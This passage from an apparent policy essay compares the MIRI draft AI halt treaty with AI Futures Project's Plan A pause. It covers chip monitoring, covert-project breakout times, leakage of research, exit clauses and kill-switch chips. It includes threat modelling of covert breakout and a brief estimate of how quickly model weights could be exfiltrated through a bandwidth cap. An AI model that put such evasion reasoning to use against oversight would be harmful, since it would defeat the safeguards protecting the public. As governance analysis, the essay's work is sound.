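Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so that limit would affect few individuals. At the monitored sites, inspectors would begin by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections.

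The training limits would affect more people. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. Many university groups can afford that, and they would need approval for such a run from the first day. A run at the 10^24 ceiling costs about $1.4 million.

Gathering chips in monitored sites leaves fewer for a covert project, but it does little against an open breakout, because a state that expels the inspectors keeps the chips, already in large clusters. To slow an open breakout, governments have to limit how many chips each country has or make sure that others can disable them.

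### What slows a follower most

Gan compares several ways to slow a follower that is six months behind a paused leader and would otherwise overtake it in 12 months. Halving diffusion, for example through better security for algorithms, adds 2.9 months to that time. Making the follower's own research 25% slower adds 1.5 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity, as limits on chips might, adds only 1.3 months.

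Whether cutting the follower's own research or cutting diffusion adds more time depends partly on the size of the lead. In the simpler version of Gan's model, a small percentage cut in research adds time in proportion to the lead, while the same cut in diffusion adds time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. With the same catch-up time, cutting diffusion adds twice as much time as cutting research if the lead is four months, and half as much if it is eight.

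The comparison also applies only to a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause, before slower chip growth has had time to matter. The next table uses Gan's equations to extend the comparison to later dates.

| Change | Catch-up time on the first day | After one year of pause | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 10.3 months | 6.5 months |
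| Follower's own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 10.0 months | 6.9 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 11.3 months | 9.4 months |

After two years, halving diffusion adds less than a month to breakout time, while halving the growth of research capacity adds almost four months. In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts until month 18.9. Halving diffusion would extend it to about month 23. Halving the growth of research capacity would keep breakout time above the 6.9-month minimum for the whole 36-month pause.

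So better security helps more in a short pause, and limits on chips help more in a long one. Gan did not estimate what any of these measures would cost, and halving diffusion may be much harder than halving chip growth. The model also leaves out new methods that researchers publish during the pause, and including them would make secrecy more valuable than it appears in the table.

### Open research and covert projects

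Under Plan A, companies would publish their code, experiments and training runs in near real time. Kokotajlo defends this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He argues that a company audited once a month could do what it liked between visits. It might also disguise dangerous training as safety research, which a few government auditors could miss. Rival companies and foreign governments reading the logs would be much harder to fool. Outside scientists could also check whether a model was safe without relying on the company selling it.

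But a covert project could read the same logs. AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects if companies published their research. If researchers worked inside secured sites and auditors published edited reports, the figure would still be 47%, mostly because people would remember ideas when they went home. It would fall to 14% if researchers had to stay at the sites and could not communicate with anyone outside.

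The earlier example of a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents can illustrate the possible effect of these leaks. Suppose methods in the declared data centres improve 3x a year, and the covert project gets the leaked share of that improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| How governments handle research | Share that leaks | Covert project's breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish almost everything | 67% | 5 years |
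| Auditors publish edited reports | 47% | 6 years |
| Researchers stay inside sealed sites | 14% | 10 years |
| No new methods reach the project | none | 14 years |

Replacing full openness with edited reports lengthens breakout time by only about a year. Slowing research would lengthen it more. If methods improved by 1.57x a year instead of 3x, the covert project would need more than seven years to break out, even with full openness. AI Futures Project wants regulators to slow new methods, and it prefers openness to edited reports because it thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects.

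That preference seems reasonable if inspectors can find nearly all the chips, but it is harder to defend if they can't, because a larger covert project would make better use of the published methods. The companies would also have to give up some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose part of its lead. AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US government to object.

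Plan A would still keep model weights secret, even from the researchers who train them. The sites would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model, the size of today's leading open models, would take less than 12 days to steal. Astral Codex Ten says the theft would take decades, but that is true only if the model is hundreds of times larger or the thief can use only a tiny share of the connection. The better protection is probably that all outgoing data would also go into a public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

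The MIRI draft largely avoids the choice between openness and secrecy by banning the research, since a covert project can't copy a method that nobody has found. But a ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips, and Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as laws. They say the bans would cover only work that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification. That boundary would be hard to draw in practice. For example, a university group looking for a cheaper way to train a medical model may find a method that also makes dangerous models cheaper to train.

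### Limits that have to tighten

The MIRI draft lets governments change its training limits after it takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, they would have to cut the 10^24 FLOP ceiling by two thirds each year to keep the permitted models at the same capability.

| Years after the agreement starts | Ceiling needed | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 79 |
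| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 |

After four years, one H100 running for a year could break the rule. With slower progress of 1.57x a year, this would take almost ten years. The limit of 16 chips would also become too high, and governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of computers. The research bans in the draft should slow this process, but the less they slow it, the stricter the chip limits have to be.

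Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course creates more. A government that can search for a single chip can also search for other things. A government that can question scientists about their unpublished work could abuse that power too, particularly if it already dislikes some of them.

Astral Codex Ten treats this as a reason not to let an agreement run for too long. The post argues that once university-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states could work, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. Stopping technology from getting that far might require measures that look authoritarian, or slower economic progress in general. A milder option, according to the post, is to cap production only of consumer chips that manufacturers have not redesigned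 to prevent AI training.

The two proposals would also affect economic growth differently. In Plan A's scenario, AI makes the economy grow so fast that governments must cap and trade compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. That figure comes from the scenario's own economic model, and many economists expect far slower growth with or without an agreement. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing AI, and Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would transform society about as much as the internet did over 20 years. Halting development would therefore still allow considerable growth. But it might delay cures for diseases, and the people who would have benefited would have little say in the decision.

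Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far too high, and note that governments demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry. Almost any economic loss is worth bearing for someone who accepts that estimate, but someone who thinks the chance is closer to one in a million would see the MIRI draft as an extraordinary amount of control for very little safety.

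### An indefinite halt or a limited pause

MIRI would respond to a falling breakout time by tightening the halt for as long as necessary, while Plan A would use a limited pause to make AI safe and then resume development.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms-control agreements eventually collapse, a covert project of the size expected under Plan A might succeed after more than a decade, and training keeps getting cheaper. A longer delay would also prolong the world's exposure to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this last reason alone would allow a delay of decades, but not centuries.

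The first reason is a strong one over long periods. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

But proceeding is dangerous too, and how long to wait depends largely on how dangerous it is. Suppose the agreement has the same 5% annual chance of collapse and that a collapse leads to catastrophe half the time. Waiting another five years then carries about an 11% risk of catastrophe. A government that thinks proceeding now carries a 15% risk should wait only if the extra research would bring that below 5%. If it thinks the risk is 40%, it should wait even if research would only bring it down to 37%. This explains much of the disagreement between the two groups, since MIRI's estimate of the risk is far above 40%.

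Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could make superintelligence safe in a decade by themselves. He thinks a billion AI systems working at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years, if they were honest. Even if governments carried out Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Plan A also gives up some breakout time to get this help. It would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research at all. Progress could be very fast near the higher of these two levels. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed takes 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and only about three more months to get the rest of the way. A state that broke out from Plan A's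 pause would start close to the end of this process.

If nobody had solved the safety problem by 2040, Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely. Governments would then face the same problem as under the MIRI draft, but with more capable models and far more chips in existence. They might find it hard to keep waiting after promising their citizens an end date.

### Deciding when to stop

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments could decide when to relax limits on training. It reviews arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

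Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that governments relax the limits only when the danger has really fallen. It is followed by how much freedom states keep, how easily they can verify that a condition is met, and whether such a condition has worked in earlier treaties. This order assumes that governments take AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s.

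| Condition | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| None, so ending the agreement generally needs everyone's consent | Nothing to verify | States have little freedom, and the limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed term, then a vote on renewal | Clear date and good precedent | The danger may not have fallen by that date |
| Any state may withdraw after extraordinary events | States keep their freedom | Others may dispute the withdrawal, as with North Korea and the NPT |
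| A council of experts agrees that AI is safe enough | Closest to the real purpose | Governments may disagree with the experts |

An expert council would need a precise question, such as how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years with and without the limits. But governments might weigh unemployment or military risks differently from the council, or be more cautious, and would resent being bound by its answer. Finke's alternative is a list of specific problems for researchers to solve, like the unsolved problems in mathematics that carry prizes. One candidate is a method for proving that an AI system meets its safety requirements. Such a proof would be easier to check than a forecast. But companies might try to satisfy the wording of a condition without making their systems safe.

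Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions for safe development. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Leaving the conditions until later seems sensible, because nobody could write a good safety test for systems that don't yet exist. It also postpones the hardest negotiation until each government knows who would gain from restarting.

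A fixed end date also deters cheating late in a pause, but only if everyone expects the pause to end on schedule. If governments might vote to extend it, a cheater may get the extra months it needs. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limits to end would prepare for a burst of new work. Their preparations would shorten breakout time as the vote approached.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how quickly a company has built a frontier data centre. Finke's concern is that a state outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to match the signatories, who would need to be free to respond before it finished building a data centre. The MIRI draft requires 12 months because it gives more weight to the danger from the state that leaves. Under Finke's proposal, Gan's follower could withdraw legally and start its breakout eight months sooner. The shorter period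 makes sense mainly if the signatories have no better way to stop an outsider.

### If the agreement collapses

If an agreement collapsed after chips had accumulated for years, the race to superintelligence could be much shorter. In Kokotajlo's example, developers who were a year away when the deal began in 2029 might need only a month in 2033.

This is plausible under Gan's square-root rule for research speed. Ten times as many chips would cut a year's work to about four months, and a hundred times as many to five weeks. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year for four years, the same work would take less than two months, even if methods didn't improve. Inspectors, diplomats and safety researchers would have to work within that time.

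Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the computing capacity that the other has added since the deal. One way is to design new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. If either China or America stopped sending codes, the other's new chips would shut down. Nobody makes such chips yet, and existing chips would not have the lock. Each country would also worry that the other had found a way round it, especially since the owner of a data centre can tamper with the hardware.

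A second, simpler way is for the United States to build its new data centres in a country like Mongolia, where China could seize them, and for China to build in a country like Canada. Kokotajlo expects staff would destroy the chips before letting the rival capture them. He thinks this would be less likely to start a major war than missiles landing near Washington. The host countries would get money and some influence over AI, but their citizens might reasonably object to living beside a target. A Chinese army entering Mongolia would also be a serious crisis, whatever the two governments had agreed beforehand.

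The threat to destroy a rival's new data centres may become less credible as economies come to depend on them. A government that carried it out would expect to lose its own data centres and suffer a depression, so a cheating rival might count on it to hesitate, at least over a small or uncertain violation.

Destroying the new chips would not restore the situation of 2029 either, because the models and methods developed since then would survive. If methods had improved by only 1.57x a year, four years of progress would cut the year's work on the original chips to about five months. AI systems as capable as the best human experts could shorten it much further.

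Governments could reduce this danger by letting fewer chips accumulate. One commenter on Plan A would go further and dismantle the chip factories, expecting a huge stock market crash but little damage outside the AI industry. That may be optimistic, since AI companies now account for so much investment.

Limiting chips would also conflict with Plan A's defence against covert projects, which depends on most progress coming from more chips. If governments froze the number of chips and still wanted AI to improve, the improvements would have to come from better methods, which a covert project could copy. Freezing both the number of chips and the methods would avoid this conflict, but that is much closer to the halt MIRI proposes.
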